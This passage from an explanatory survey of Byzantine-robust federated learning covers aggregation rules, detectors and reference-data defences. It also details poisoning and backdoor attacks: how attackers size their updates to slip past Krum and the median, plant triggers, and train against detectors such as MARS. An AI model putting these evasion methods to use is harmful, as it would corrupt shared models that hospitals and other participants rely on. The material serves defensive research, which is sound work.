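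If this holds, the update Krum chooses is, on average, less than 90 degrees from the true gradient, so training moves downhill. Blanchard and colleagues proved that, under further conditions on the loss, the model reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most η√d σ, but they did not prove that the gradient shrinks any further.

This condition is hard to meet. With 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, η is about 36, so the true gradient has to be about 36 times as long as the noise. Clients can reduce the noise by computing their gradients on more examples, but the noise falls only with the square root of the batch size. If the noise from one example is as long as the gradient, each client needs a batch of about 1,300 examples. The gradient also shrinks as the model improves, so the condition eventually fails in any long training run.

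Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how accurate a robust method can be. In their setting, m clients hold q examples each, all from the same distribution, and a share α of the clients is Byzantine. They proved that for strongly convex losses (roughly, losses shaped like a bowl) no method can have an error of a lower order than

α/√q + 1/√(mq)

Gradient descent with the trimmed mean achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the server drops at least a fraction α of the values at each end. The median adds a 1/q term, which matters only when each client holds fewer examples than there are clients. However, the median relies on a weaker assumption about the data, that the gradients' skewness is bounded, while the trimmed mean requires extreme gradients to be exponentially rare.

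The first term in the formula is the damage that attackers do, and it does not depend on m. Suppose each client has 100 examples and 10% of clients are Byzantine. The first term is then 0.01 for any number of clients, while the second falls from 0.01 with 100 clients to 0.001 with 10,000. Recruiting more clients does not reduce the damage from attackers if they make up the same share of clients.

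Yin and colleagues also tested both rules on MNIST, with malicious clients that replaced each digit's label y with 9 − y. With one malicious client among ten, a neural network reached 77.3% accuracy under averaging, 87.4% with the median and 90.7% with the trimmed mean, compared with 94.3% without an attack.

Yin and colleagues describe an earlier method by Chen, Su and Xu, in which the server averages the clients' updates within groups and then takes the geometric median of the group averages. It guarantees an error of order √α/√q + 1/√(mq) for strongly convex losses. The first term is worse than the best possible, which has α in place of the larger √α. The method also fails if every group contains an attacker.

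These formulas leave out the number of parameters, d, a serious omission for neural networks. The full theorem for the median requires √(d log(…)/m) to be less than one half, so there must be several times as many clients as parameters. A small digit-recognition network has about 80,000 parameters, so the theorem would apply only with more than 320,000 clients in every round. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound is proportional to d. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if the gradients are known only to have bounded covariance, both rules must have an error of order σ√(αd), while the best possible order is σ√α. For a million parameters, the difference is a factor of a thousand. Rules with the better rate exist, but the early ones were slow to compute for large models.

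Aggregation rules that select a value near the middle of the clients' gradients can fail even with no attackers. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, trained a model on a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before. All 16 clients were honest, drew from the same data and computed each gradient on a single image. Most gradients in a round came from the two most common digits, and Krum, the median and the geometric median treated the rest as outliers. The resulting models learned only those two digits and reached 75% accuracy. The trimmed mean did not have this problem.

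Krum discards almost all of the honest clients' work, so practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a version that reruns Krum after each selection, but left open the faster version that scores the updates only once. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. It defines a coefficient that measures how accurately a rule estimates the honest mean when attackers are present, and bounds it from above and below for MultiKrum. These bounds are never worse than Krum's and are better in realistic conditions. The paper also tightens the known bounds for Krum. Bulyan is slow because it runs Krum many times. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) proposed a faster variant, multi-Bulyan,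 and proved that it is resilient and learns at (m − f)/m of the speed of averaging.

### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

In all of these theorems, the limit on how far attackers can move the result depends on how much honest updates differ. An attacker can still do whatever fits inside that spread. In the earlier example, the attacker could send 0.8 instead of −10.

| Attacker sends | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
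|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1.22 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The honest mean is 0.975. Under the subtle attack, plain averaging comes closest to it and Krum is furthest away. Krum picks 0.8 because two clients now send that value, and having a neighbour at distance zero keeps each one's score low.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) uses this principle in an attack. The malicious clients estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter across clients, which they can do from their own honestly computed updates alone if all clients' data are alike. They then all send μ + zσ for every parameter, with z small enough that some honest clients' values are further from the mean.

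The attackers choose z by working out how many honest clients they need, in addition to their own, to control the median. With 24 malicious clients among 50, they need two more for a majority, so z must be low enough that about two honest clients lie beyond it. Baruch and colleagues calculated z = 1.75 by requiring 48 of the 50 clients to lie below the value. But only the 26 honest clients can lie beyond it, so the requirement should be that 24 of those 26 lie below, which gives a z of about 1.43. Their experiments used 1.5 or less.

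A shift of one standard deviation can reverse a parameter's update, because the noise in a single parameter is often much larger than the gradient. Suppose that honest clients send 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who shifts this by one standard deviation against the gradient sends −0.9, and about one honest client in six sends something lower. If the server adopts −0.9, the parameter moves in the wrong direction, nine times as far as it should have moved.

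An idealised calculation shows why Krum selects a malicious update. If the noise is independent across all d parameters, with the same standard deviation σ, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ². Between an honest and a malicious update it is (1 + z²)dσ², which is also 2dσ² when z = 1, and between two identical malicious updates it is zero. With 50 clients, ten of them malicious, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 38 nearest neighbours. An honest update scores 38 × 2 = 76, in units of dσ². A malicious one has nine identical neighbours and 29 honest ones, so it scores 29 × 2 = 58, and Krum selects the update with the lowest score.

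Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients, about 20% of them malicious, and z = 1. Their small network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The accuracy losses they report must be percentages of that figure, not percentage points, because Krum's loss is greater than 59.6%.

| Rule | Loss of accuracy | Accuracy left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
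| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

With Krum, making 5% of the clients malicious was enough to cause a 33% loss. Averaging did best because it dilutes the malicious updates with all the honest ones. But a server cannot simply go back to averaging, because an attacker could then send a huge update from one client and use the rest for the subtle attack.

The same method can plant a backdoor. The attackers train a model that responds to the trigger and then limit each parameter to the range μ ± zσ. With z = 0.2 and 12 of the 51 clients malicious, a bright square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image produced the attackers' label 80.7% of the time with the trimmed mean, 84.3% with Bulyan and 95.1% with Krum, but only 7.3% with averaging. On MNIST, with larger deviations, the backdoor worked every time, even with averaging.

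### Attacks designed for a particular rule

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) treats the attack as an optimisation problem. In each round, the attackers work out whether each parameter would rise or fall without them, then look for updates that push the combined model as far as possible in the opposite direction. Against Krum, they subtract an amount λ from every parameter that would rise and add it to every parameter that would fall. The other malicious clients send nearly the same update, which makes it look well supported. They start with a large λ and halve it until Krum picks their update. Against the median and the trimmed mean, they send values just above the highest or just below the lowest honest value of each parameter, whichever does more damage.

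In the experiments, 20 of 100 clients were malicious. Attackers with full knowledge saw every honest update, while those with partial knowledge estimated the honest values from their own clients. These are the error rates of the resulting neural networks:

| Task | Rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| | Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
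| | Median | 6% | 28% | 32% |
| Images of tumour tissue | Krum | 29% | 73% | 81% |
| | Trimmed mean | 17% | 69% | 69% |
| | Median | 17% | 57% | 63% |

Random noise barely affected the digit models, so a rule that passes a test with random noise may still fail badly against an attacker who knows the rule. The results are consistent with the theorems, which give the error only up to a constant factor. As Fang and colleagues point out, an error of order 1/√q could be 1/√q or 100/√q. The experiments also gave clients different mixtures of classes, while the theorems assume that all data come from one distribution. When clients' data differ, honest updates vary more, so attackers can send more extreme updates without standing out.

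*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) made this kind of attack more systematic. Its attackers start from an average of honest updates, choose a harmful direction, such as the opposite of that average, and go as far in that direction as the defence allows. If they know the server's aggregation rule, they use it to find the limit. Otherwise, they use one of two distance limits. In the Min-Max attack, the malicious update's distance from any honest update may not exceed the largest distance between two honest updates. In Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update.

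In the five-client example, the two most distant honest updates, 0.8 and 1.2, are 0.4 apart. A Min-Max attacker pushing downward can therefore submit a value as low as 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, the malicious value that Krum selected. This limit keeps the attacker inside the honest range when there is only one parameter, but with d parameters and the idealised noise described above, the attacker can shift every parameter by one standard deviation at once, a total distance of σ√d.

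The new attacks were considerably stronger than earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker had no knowledge of the honest updates, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* lowered accuracy by 30.0 points and the Fang attack by 11.8. The new attack lowered it by 45.6 points when it was designed for the server's rule and by 44.5 when it was not, so keeping the rule secret gave almost no protection. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute the Fang attack's poor result to its working well on the artificially divided data of the original experiments but not on identically distributed or very unbalanced data.

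*FedReview* (2024) reports that Min-Max and Min-Sum were ineffective in realistic federated training even when the server used no defence. Researchers usually test the attacks on single gradients or on updates from a few training steps. After the longer local training that is normal in FedAvg, the limit left the malicious updates too small to cancel out the honest ones. This is a reasonable objection to using the attacks to test undefended averaging, which dilutes small deviations anyway. It is less reassuring for a server that uses Krum, because a malicious update that the server selects does not have to outweigh the others. Researchers still use the attacks as standard tests, for example in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026).

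### Using the clients' history

The rules described so far use only the current round's updates, and Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this is a fundamental weakness. Suppose that a tenth of the updates in every round lean to the left. This could happen because a tenth of the clients are malicious and always send such updates, or because all clients are honest and each happens to draw unusual examples a tenth of the time. The correct model differs between the two cases, but a server that keeps no record of who sent what receives the same collection of updates in both. Any rule without memory must therefore get at least one case wrong, and more rounds of training do not help. For a strongly convex loss, the remaining error is at least of order δσ²/μ, where δ is the share of attackers, σ² the variance of the honest gradients and μ the curvature of the loss. The result applies to the median,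 the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan.

A server with a memory can tell the two cases apart, because in the first the same clients lean to the left every time. Karimireddy and colleagues use this through momentum, a running average of a client's gradients. Instead of its latest gradient gᵢ, each client sends

vᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βvᵢ

where β is between 0 and 1 and sets how slowly old gradients fade. The server then applies a robust rule to these averages. Honest noise changes from round to round and largely cancels out, while a steady malicious push does not. With β = 0.9, the standard deviation of independent noise falls to about 23% of its original value, so a constant shift of one standard deviation becomes a shift of 4.4. With β = 0.99 it becomes a shift of 14. Attackers can respond by making their push smaller, but then they also do less harm.

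In ordinary training, it usually makes no difference whether the clients or the server compute momentum. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020) pointed out in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* that this holds only when the server averages the updates. A robust rule has to choose between updates, so the noise must be reduced before the server applies the rule. They proved that computing momentum on the clients lowers the ratio of noise to gradient, which is the quantity that limits Krum. With β = 0.9 and a slowly changing gradient, each client would need a batch of about 70 examples, instead of the roughly 1,300 in the earlier calculation.

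Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with a new rule, centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result v and moves it towards the average of the updates, but limits each client's pull to a distance τ:

v ← v + (1/m) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

where xᵢ is what client i sent. In the five-client example, let v be 1.0 and τ be 0.5. The honest clients pull by −0.2, −0.1, 0 and +0.2, and the rule cuts the attacker's pull from −11 to −0.5. The total is −0.6, a fifth of which is −0.12, so the result is 0.88. Unlike Krum or the median, the rule uses every honest update, including those from rare classes.

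Together, momentum and centred clipping restore the convergence that rules without memory lose. The bound on the average squared gradient is of order σ√((1/m + δ)/T) after T rounds, so it keeps shrinking as training continues, even though attackers can slow training down. With 100 clients, 10% of them attackers, the formula implies that reaching the same bound takes about eleven times as many rounds as with no attackers.

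The proof covers at most 10% attackers, and its constants are very loose. For a single round, it allows a squared error of 4,000δ times the squared spread of the honest updates, so at δ = 0.1 the error can be 20 times the spread. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to improve these constants, and the method did much better in their experiments. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, of which five were attackers in most tests and 11 in one. Momentum generally improved all the rules they tried, including the median and Krum. Centred clipping did best in almost every test, and against the attack from *A Little Is Enough* it performed almost as well as training without attackers.

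Attackers can also keep malicious updates consistent over many rounds, as in the *PoisonedFL* attack. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), who proposed it, argue that earlier attacks were weaker than they could have been because the malicious clients coordinated only within each round.

Momentum also depends on the same clients coming back. The proof assumes that the set of attackers stays fixed throughout training, and Karimireddy and colleagues show that no method converges if it can change from round to round. They suggest registering all participants in advance, which is realistic for ten hospitals that take part in every round. In cross-device learning, a phone that takes part only once has no earlier gradients to average, so the server can mostly use only rules without memory. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors, which Karimireddy and colleagues consider a separate, open problem.

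## Relying on a detector: finding and excluding suspicious updates

The server can try to identify malicious updates, exclude them and average the rest as usual, instead of limiting every extreme value. The case for detection is that, to make the model respond to a trigger, a client has to send a different update from the one it would have sent honestly. If the server can find that difference, it can remove the source of the backdoor without distorting the other clients' updates. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, add that defences which only reduce the influence of malicious updates still let some of it into the model.

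In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) measured the possible drawbacks of the alternative, which is to add random noise to the combined model to disrupt the backdoor. They trained an intrusion detector on network traffic from smart-home devices, with 40 of 100 clients malicious. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the main-task accuracy.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise only | Filtering, then noise | Filtering, clipping, then noise |
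|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Without a filter, the noise that removed the backdoor also ruined the model. With one, a tenth of that noise was enough.

Detectors differ mainly in which trace they look for.

### Clients that are too alike

An attacker who controls many clients usually gives them all the same goal, so their updates point in similar directions. Honest clients' updates vary more because their data differ. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) uses this difference in a defence called FoolsGold. The server adds up each client's past updates and computes the cosine similarity between each pair of totals, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The more similar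 a client's total is to its closest match, the less weight the server gives that client's update.

An honest client may happen to resemble a malicious one. To reduce false positives, FoolsGold includes a step called pardoning, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) explains. If client C resembles client A, but A resembles another client more, the server scales down the similarity that counts against C. It then rescales all the weights so that the highest is 1, on the assumption that at least one client is honest, and pushes them towards 0 or 1.

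Suppose A and B are malicious and have a similarity of 0.98, while the honest client C has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. Pardoning multiplies C's 0.5 by 0.5/0.98, which gives about 0.26. Each client's weight is one minus its highest similarity, so A and B get 0.02 each and C gets 0.74. Rescaling turns these into 0.03 and 1, and the last step cuts 0.03 to zero. The server therefore uses only C's update even though two-thirds of the clients are malicious, which no robust aggregation rule that depends on an honest majority could do.

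The method can miss a single attacker, because no second attacker sends similar updates. It can also penalise two hospitals whose similar patients lead to similar updates. When all clients draw their data from the same pool, honest updates also resemble each other, so similarity is weaker evidence of an attack.

### Clients that break with their own past

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, object that robust aggregation can resist only a small number of malicious clients. Their detector compares each client with its own record. An honest client's data stay the same, so its update should change only because the shared model has changed. In the simplest case, where clients send gradients, the server predicts client i's next gradient as

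ĝᵢ,ₜ = gᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + H(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

where gᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the client's previous gradient and H estimates how quickly gradients change as the parameters change. The server calculates H from the shared models and combined updates of recent rounds.

For a model with one parameter, suppose that a client last sent 0.30, the parameter has since fallen by 0.5, and H is 0.2. The server predicts that the client will next send 0.30 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.20. If the client sends 0.22, the prediction error is only 0.02, but if it sends −0.60, the error is 0.80. The server averages each client's errors over several rounds and checks whether the clients fall into distinct groups. If they do, it removes the group with the larger errors and restarts training.

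This should work best against attackers who compute a new harmful update every round. A client that trains as instructed on poisoned data may be as predictable as an honest one. FLDetector was also inaccurate in many of the tests in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), which attributes this to differences between clients' data.

### Updates that point in an unusual direction

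Earlier detectors often sorted the updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one. That throws away honest work when there are no attackers. Attackers can also send a few absurd decoys, which form the small group while the real backdoor passes with the honest updates. FLAME avoids fixing the number of groups:

1. The server computes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between every two clients' models. Enlarging an update to boost an attack does not help it past this check.
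2. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for one dense group that contains more than half of the clients. The server excludes every model outside it.
3. The server shrinks any remaining update that is longer than the median length of all the updates.
4. It averages the results and adds random noise in proportion to that median.

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. The attackers constrained their training to make their updates look ordinary. FLAME reduced the attack success rate from 81.9% to 0%, and main-task accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.9%, close to the 92.2% reached without an attack. FLAME also reduced the success rate of an edge-case backdoor from 42.8% to 4.0%, but accuracy fell from 84.3% to 79.3%.

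The filter seems to have contributed little to the main CIFAR-10 result. Only 23.8% of the models it excluded were malicious, and excluding clients at random would have given about 20%. Of the models it admitted, 13.8% were malicious, so clipping and noise must have counteracted those. Nguyen and colleagues say that the filter is meant to catch the most harmful models, not all of them. In another test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious and each poisoned a different share of its data, which left no clear gap between them and the honest clients. The backdoor worked every time when the filter was used alone, but never against all of FLAME. FLAME therefore relies on limiting each model's influence at least as much as on detection, and it needs an honest majority.

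AlignIns, the method of Xu and colleagues, checks the direction of each client's update in two ways. It measures the cosine similarity between the update and the current shared model. It also takes a vote among the clients on whether each parameter should rise or fall, and counts how often each client agrees with the outcome on the 30% of parameters that client changes most. The server excludes any client whose result on either check is more than one standard deviation from the median, then clips and averages the remaining updates. This rule also excludes clients that agree too much, so it caught attackers who scored perfectly by copying the majority's direction on every parameter.

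In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly and at random among 20 clients. Four were malicious and added a small trigger to half of their training images. AlignIns reduced the attack success rate from 67.6% to 2.2%. Without an attack, its main-task accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 89.5% for plain averaging.

One standard deviation is a strict limit. If honest results followed a normal distribution and the two checks were independent, the checks would exclude about 53% of clients in a round with no attackers. This does little harm when the clients' data are interchangeable, as they were here. Xu and colleagues found that raising both limits to two standard deviations let the same attack succeed 57% of the time on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data.

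An attacker who knows which distance the server measures can keep that distance small. *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (2023) therefore combines three measures: Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between parameters), Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. The server computes all three for each update, adjusts for their different scales and the correlations between them, and keeps the updates that are least unusual overall. On CIFAR-10, an edge-case attack that kept its updates close to the shared model succeeded 54% to 67% of the time when the server used one measure, 6.6% when it used Manhattan distance and cosine similarity, and 3.1% when it used all three.

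### Signs of a backdoor inside the model

In *MARS*, Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue that the lengths of updates, and the distances and similarities between them, are only loosely connected with backdoors, so attackers can imitate honest values. They illustrate this with 3DFed, an attack that disguises its updates with noise and decoys and checks whether the server has accepted them. In one round, the similarity between malicious updates was about −0.08, while that between two honest clients' updates reached 0.77, so a server looking for clients that are too alike would have suspected the honest ones.

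*DeepSight* (2022) instead examines each client's model to try to infer what kind of data the client trained on. A classifier has one output neuron for each class, and training on many examples of one class changes that class's neuron most. The server uses the pattern of changes to estimate how varied the client's data were. It also feeds random inputs to the client's model and the shared model and compares their predictions, which requires no real data. It then groups clients with similar results. The server labels a model suspicious if its training data seem unusually uniform, as they would if the attacker had given many examples the same false label. If at least a third of a group is suspicious, the server excludes the whole group. An honest client with unusual data is therefore not excluded merely for being different. Clipping limits the damage from poisoned models that the filter misses.

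MARS looks for neurons that could react strongly to a trigger. The server has neither the trigger nor the clients' data, so it cannot compare each neuron's output with and without the trigger. MARS therefore uses the neuron's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change for a given change in its input, which the server can calculate from the parameters alone. This is only an upper limit, so a high value does not prove that the neuron is part of a backdoor.

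For each model, MARS keeps the highest 5% of values in every layer. Two backdoored models may use different neurons, so MARS compares the values in order of size and ignores their positions. In Wan and colleagues' example, two backdoored models have the values (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (5, 5, 3, 2, 2). Once sorted, these differ from each other by only 0.4 on average, but from an honest model with the values (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) by 2.0 and 2.4. The server divides the models into two groups and discards the group with the higher values. If the groups are almost the same, it keeps both.

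Wan and colleagues tested MARS with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Each round used 20 clients, always including four attackers. On CIFAR-10, MARS reduced 3DFed's success rate from 96.8% to 9.9%, about the same as the 9.3% they measured with no attackers. Main-task accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 84.4% under plain averaging. MARS caught every attacker and excluded no honest client.

MARS also worked when 95% of the clients were malicious, because it does not assume that the larger group is honest. But attackers who know about MARS can remove this advantage by adding a penalty to their training that keeps the values it uses to detect them low. With a strong enough penalty, their values fell below the honest ones, and MARS kept every attacker and discarded 97.5% of the honest clients. Accuracy dropped to 10%, no better than guessing. Wan and colleagues fixed this by keeping the larger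 group instead, but the defence then needs an honest majority.

### A signal planted by the server

In *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024), the server plants a harmless backdoor of its own before sending out the model, using images unlike anything in the clients' task. Honest training tends to erase this backdoor, but Li and Dai observe that a new backdoor with the same target label helps to preserve it. When the clients return their models, the server checks how often each one still gives the planted labels. If the accuracy for any class is above a threshold, the server flags the client and takes that class to be the attacker's target.

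*Coward* (2025) points out that a model can give the planted label in this test without having preserved the server's signal, because neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to an arbitrary class with high confidence. *Coward* instead uses the opposite effect, in which a new backdoor overwrites an existing one, and flags clients whose models have lost the signal.

### Why false alarms can outnumber attackers

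Three figures describe how well a detector works:

- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of malicious clients that it flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged clients that are malicious.

(Nguyen and colleagues use the name "true positive rate" for precision, so their figures need care.)

Precision depends on how common attackers are. If a share p of the clients is malicious, recall is r and the false positive rate is f, then

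precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Consider a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, applied to 10,000 updates.

| Share of malicious updates | Malicious updates flagged | Honest updates flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The detector is equally good in every row. As attackers become rarer, it catches fewer of them but wrongly flags about as many honest clients. If 0.1% of updates are malicious, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.09% for most alarms to be correct.

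FLAME, AlignIns and MARS all reported their main results with 20% malicious clients, where the problem is least visible. Even a perfect record in a small experiment is weak evidence of how a detector would perform when malicious clients are rarer. A detector that flags none of 1,000 honest updates could still have a false positive rate of about 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, the last row of the table would have 30 false alarms and nine correct ones.

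A strict filter can have low precision even when attackers are common. When Wan and colleagues tested FLAME against model replacement on CIFAR-10, it excluded all four attackers but also five of the 16 honest clients, a precision of 44%. This is the result one would expect if FLAME had kept the smallest group it allows, 11 of the 20 clients.

The harm from false alarms depends on whether the server excludes only the flagged update or expels the client. Leaving 5% of honest updates out of one round hardly slows training. But if the server expelled every client after its first alarm, a 5% false positive rate would leave fewer than one honest client in a hundred after 100 rounds, assuming errors were independent between rounds. In practice, errors probably fall repeatedly on the same clients with rare data. A detector that excludes honest clients but misses the attackers also makes the attack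 stronger. If it removes nine of 16 honest clients and none of four attackers, the malicious share of the remaining clients rises from 20% to 36%.

### Detectors that need a client's history

FoolsGold and FLDetector both use records of individual clients, so, like client momentum, they suit a group of hospitals better than a network of phones. In the earlier example, where each of 1,000 rounds uses 1,000 of 10 million phones, only about one phone in 200 takes part more than once. FLDetector could not predict updates for the others, and for those that returned, the previous update would usually be hundreds of rounds old. FoolsGold could still compare the phones within a round, but it would have only one noisy update from each.

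The records would also be large. A running total for a model with 10 million parameters takes about 40 megabytes, so totals for 10 million phones would take 400 terabytes. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* notes this memory requirement and adds that the number of comparisons FoolsGold makes grows with the square of the number of clients. A round with 5,000 phones would need about 12.5 million comparisons.

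FLAME, AlignIns and MARS examine each round separately, and Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that updates are anonymous. These detectors can handle phones that take part only once, but they cannot combine weak evidence from several rounds against a client that pushes the model slightly in every round. They also need access to each update, which secure aggregation prevents. Nguyen and colleagues built a private version of FLAME in which two servers that do not collude each hold half of the information and run the detector jointly. For a word-prediction model with about 20 million parameters and 100 clients, one round took the servers about six hours.

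## Relying on clean reference data

Robust aggregation rules and most detectors compare clients with one another, so they need the honest clients to outnumber the malicious ones. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) attributes this limit to the lack of a "root of trust". A server that has only the clients' updates must treat every client as a possible attacker. If it also has a few clean examples of its own, it can compute an update from them and check which clients' updates agree with it. This could work even if most clients were malicious.

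### How FLTrust uses its own data

The service provider first collects a small clean dataset for the task, called the root dataset. About 100 examples are enough, according to Cao and colleagues, and employees could produce or label them by hand. Each round then has four extra steps, all on the server:

1. The server trains the current shared model on the root dataset, as a client would, which gives a server update g₀.
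2. It computes the cosine similarity between g₀ and each client's update gᵢ and replaces negative values with zero. The result is the client's trust score, TSᵢ.
3. It rescales every client's update to the length of g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

In symbols, the combined update is

g = (1 / Σⱼ TSⱼ) Σᵢ TSᵢ (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ

Suppose that a model has two parameters and the server update is (1, 0).

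| Client's update | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (−5, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

The weighted sum is (1.36, 0.48). Dividing it by the total trust of 1.6 gives (0.85, 0.30). A plain average would be (0, 1.75), because the fourth client's update cancels out all progress on the first parameter. FLTrust gives the third client no influence, although it could be honest and have a kind of data that the root dataset lacks.

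The server update provides the reference direction and length but is not included in the average. When Cao and colleagues included it with a trust score of 1, an adaptive attack on MNIST raised the error rate to 94%, compared with 6% for the standard version.

The main experiments used a root dataset of 100 examples, drawn at random from the same data as the clients' examples. On CIFAR-10, 20 of the 100 clients were malicious, and the data differed from client to client. The first three rows give error rates.

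| | Averaging | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16% | 54% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Attack designed for the trimmed mean and median | 81% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
| Attack designed for FLTrust | 90% | 58% | 69% | 82% | 20% |
| Success rate of a backdoor in enlarged updates | 100% | 7% | 96% | 96% | 2% |

On all six datasets tested, FLTrust's error rate under untargeted attacks was at most four percentage points above that of averaging without an attack. The error rate stayed close to that level under the adaptive attack with 40% to 60% of clients malicious, depending on the dataset. Cao and colleagues also report that FLTrust withstood 90% malicious clients on MNIST with unevenly divided data, but in their summary of the adaptive attack they give only "over 40%" for the same dataset.

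They also proved a bound on the distance between the trained model and the best possible one, for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and a root dataset from the same distribution as the clients' data. The error that remains after long training is proportional to

σ₁ √(2/|D₀|) √(d log 6 + log(3/δ))

where |D₀| is the size of the root dataset, d the number of parameters, σ₁ a measure of the noise in the gradients and δ the probability that the bound fails. With 100 examples and 100,000 parameters, this is about 60σ₁, so the theorem promises little for a neural network. The case for FLTrust rests on the experiments.

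### Scoring updates by loss and by fairness

A server can also use clean data to test what each update does to the model. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score a gradient u by

f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

where x stands for the current parameters, γ is the step size and f is the loss on a few examples held by the server. The first two terms measure how far the update lowers the loss, and the last penalises long updates. The server draws new examples after the updates arrive, so attackers cannot tailor their updates to them. It then discards the b lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest.

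Xie and colleagues proved that Zeno can work with a single honest client, but b must be at least the number of attackers, so tolerating 19 attackers among 20 clients means using only one update per round. The server's examples must also represent the overall data. When clients hold different data, the analysis assumes that the server has the entire training dataset. This assumption is realistic if a company sends parts of its own data to volunteers' computers, but not in federated learning.

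Khan and colleagues explain that in Sageflow, the server weights each client's update by the loss of that client's model on a small dataset. They also describe a filter that computes the loss with and without each update and removes the updates that raise it. Fang and colleagues proposed this filter along with their attacks but, according to Cao and colleagues, found it ineffective in many cases.

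A reference dataset can include requirements other than accuracy. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, consider attackers who try to make a model both less accurate and less fair, for example by switching the recorded sex of people in their training data. The server holds 1% of the original training data and generates synthetic records amounting to another 4%. It trains a reference model on these records, weighted so that group membership and outcome are statistically independent. Each client's trust score is then

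Trust = Dev × e^(−τ·Fair)

Dev is FLTrust's clipped cosine similarity. Fair is the difference in the client model's true positive rate between two groups, and τ sets how much that difference lowers the score. If τ is 5, a client with a similarity of 0.6 and a difference of 0.2 scores about 0.22. The server averages the updates whose scores exceed a threshold.

Li and colleagues tested GuardFed on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, and Adult, a dataset for predicting income. With 20% of clients malicious and data divided evenly, the gap between groups on COMPAS was 0.048 with GuardFed and 0.197 with FLTrust. GuardFed was also more accurate (65.8% against 63.4%). On Adult the gaps were 0.051 and 0.214, but FLTrust's gap was 0.274 even without an attack, so GuardFed's advantage there cannot come only from resisting attackers. GuardFed's accuracy varied by less than 1.5% as the share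 of attackers rose to 50%. The experiments used only tables of personal records with two groups and did not test backdoors.

GuardFed can be seen as an extension of FLTrust that also trusts the provider's choice of fairness measure. Its synthetic records enlarge the reference dataset, but they reproduce the distributions and correlations in the original 1%, so they cannot add information about people missing from that 1%.

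### Borrowing the clients' data

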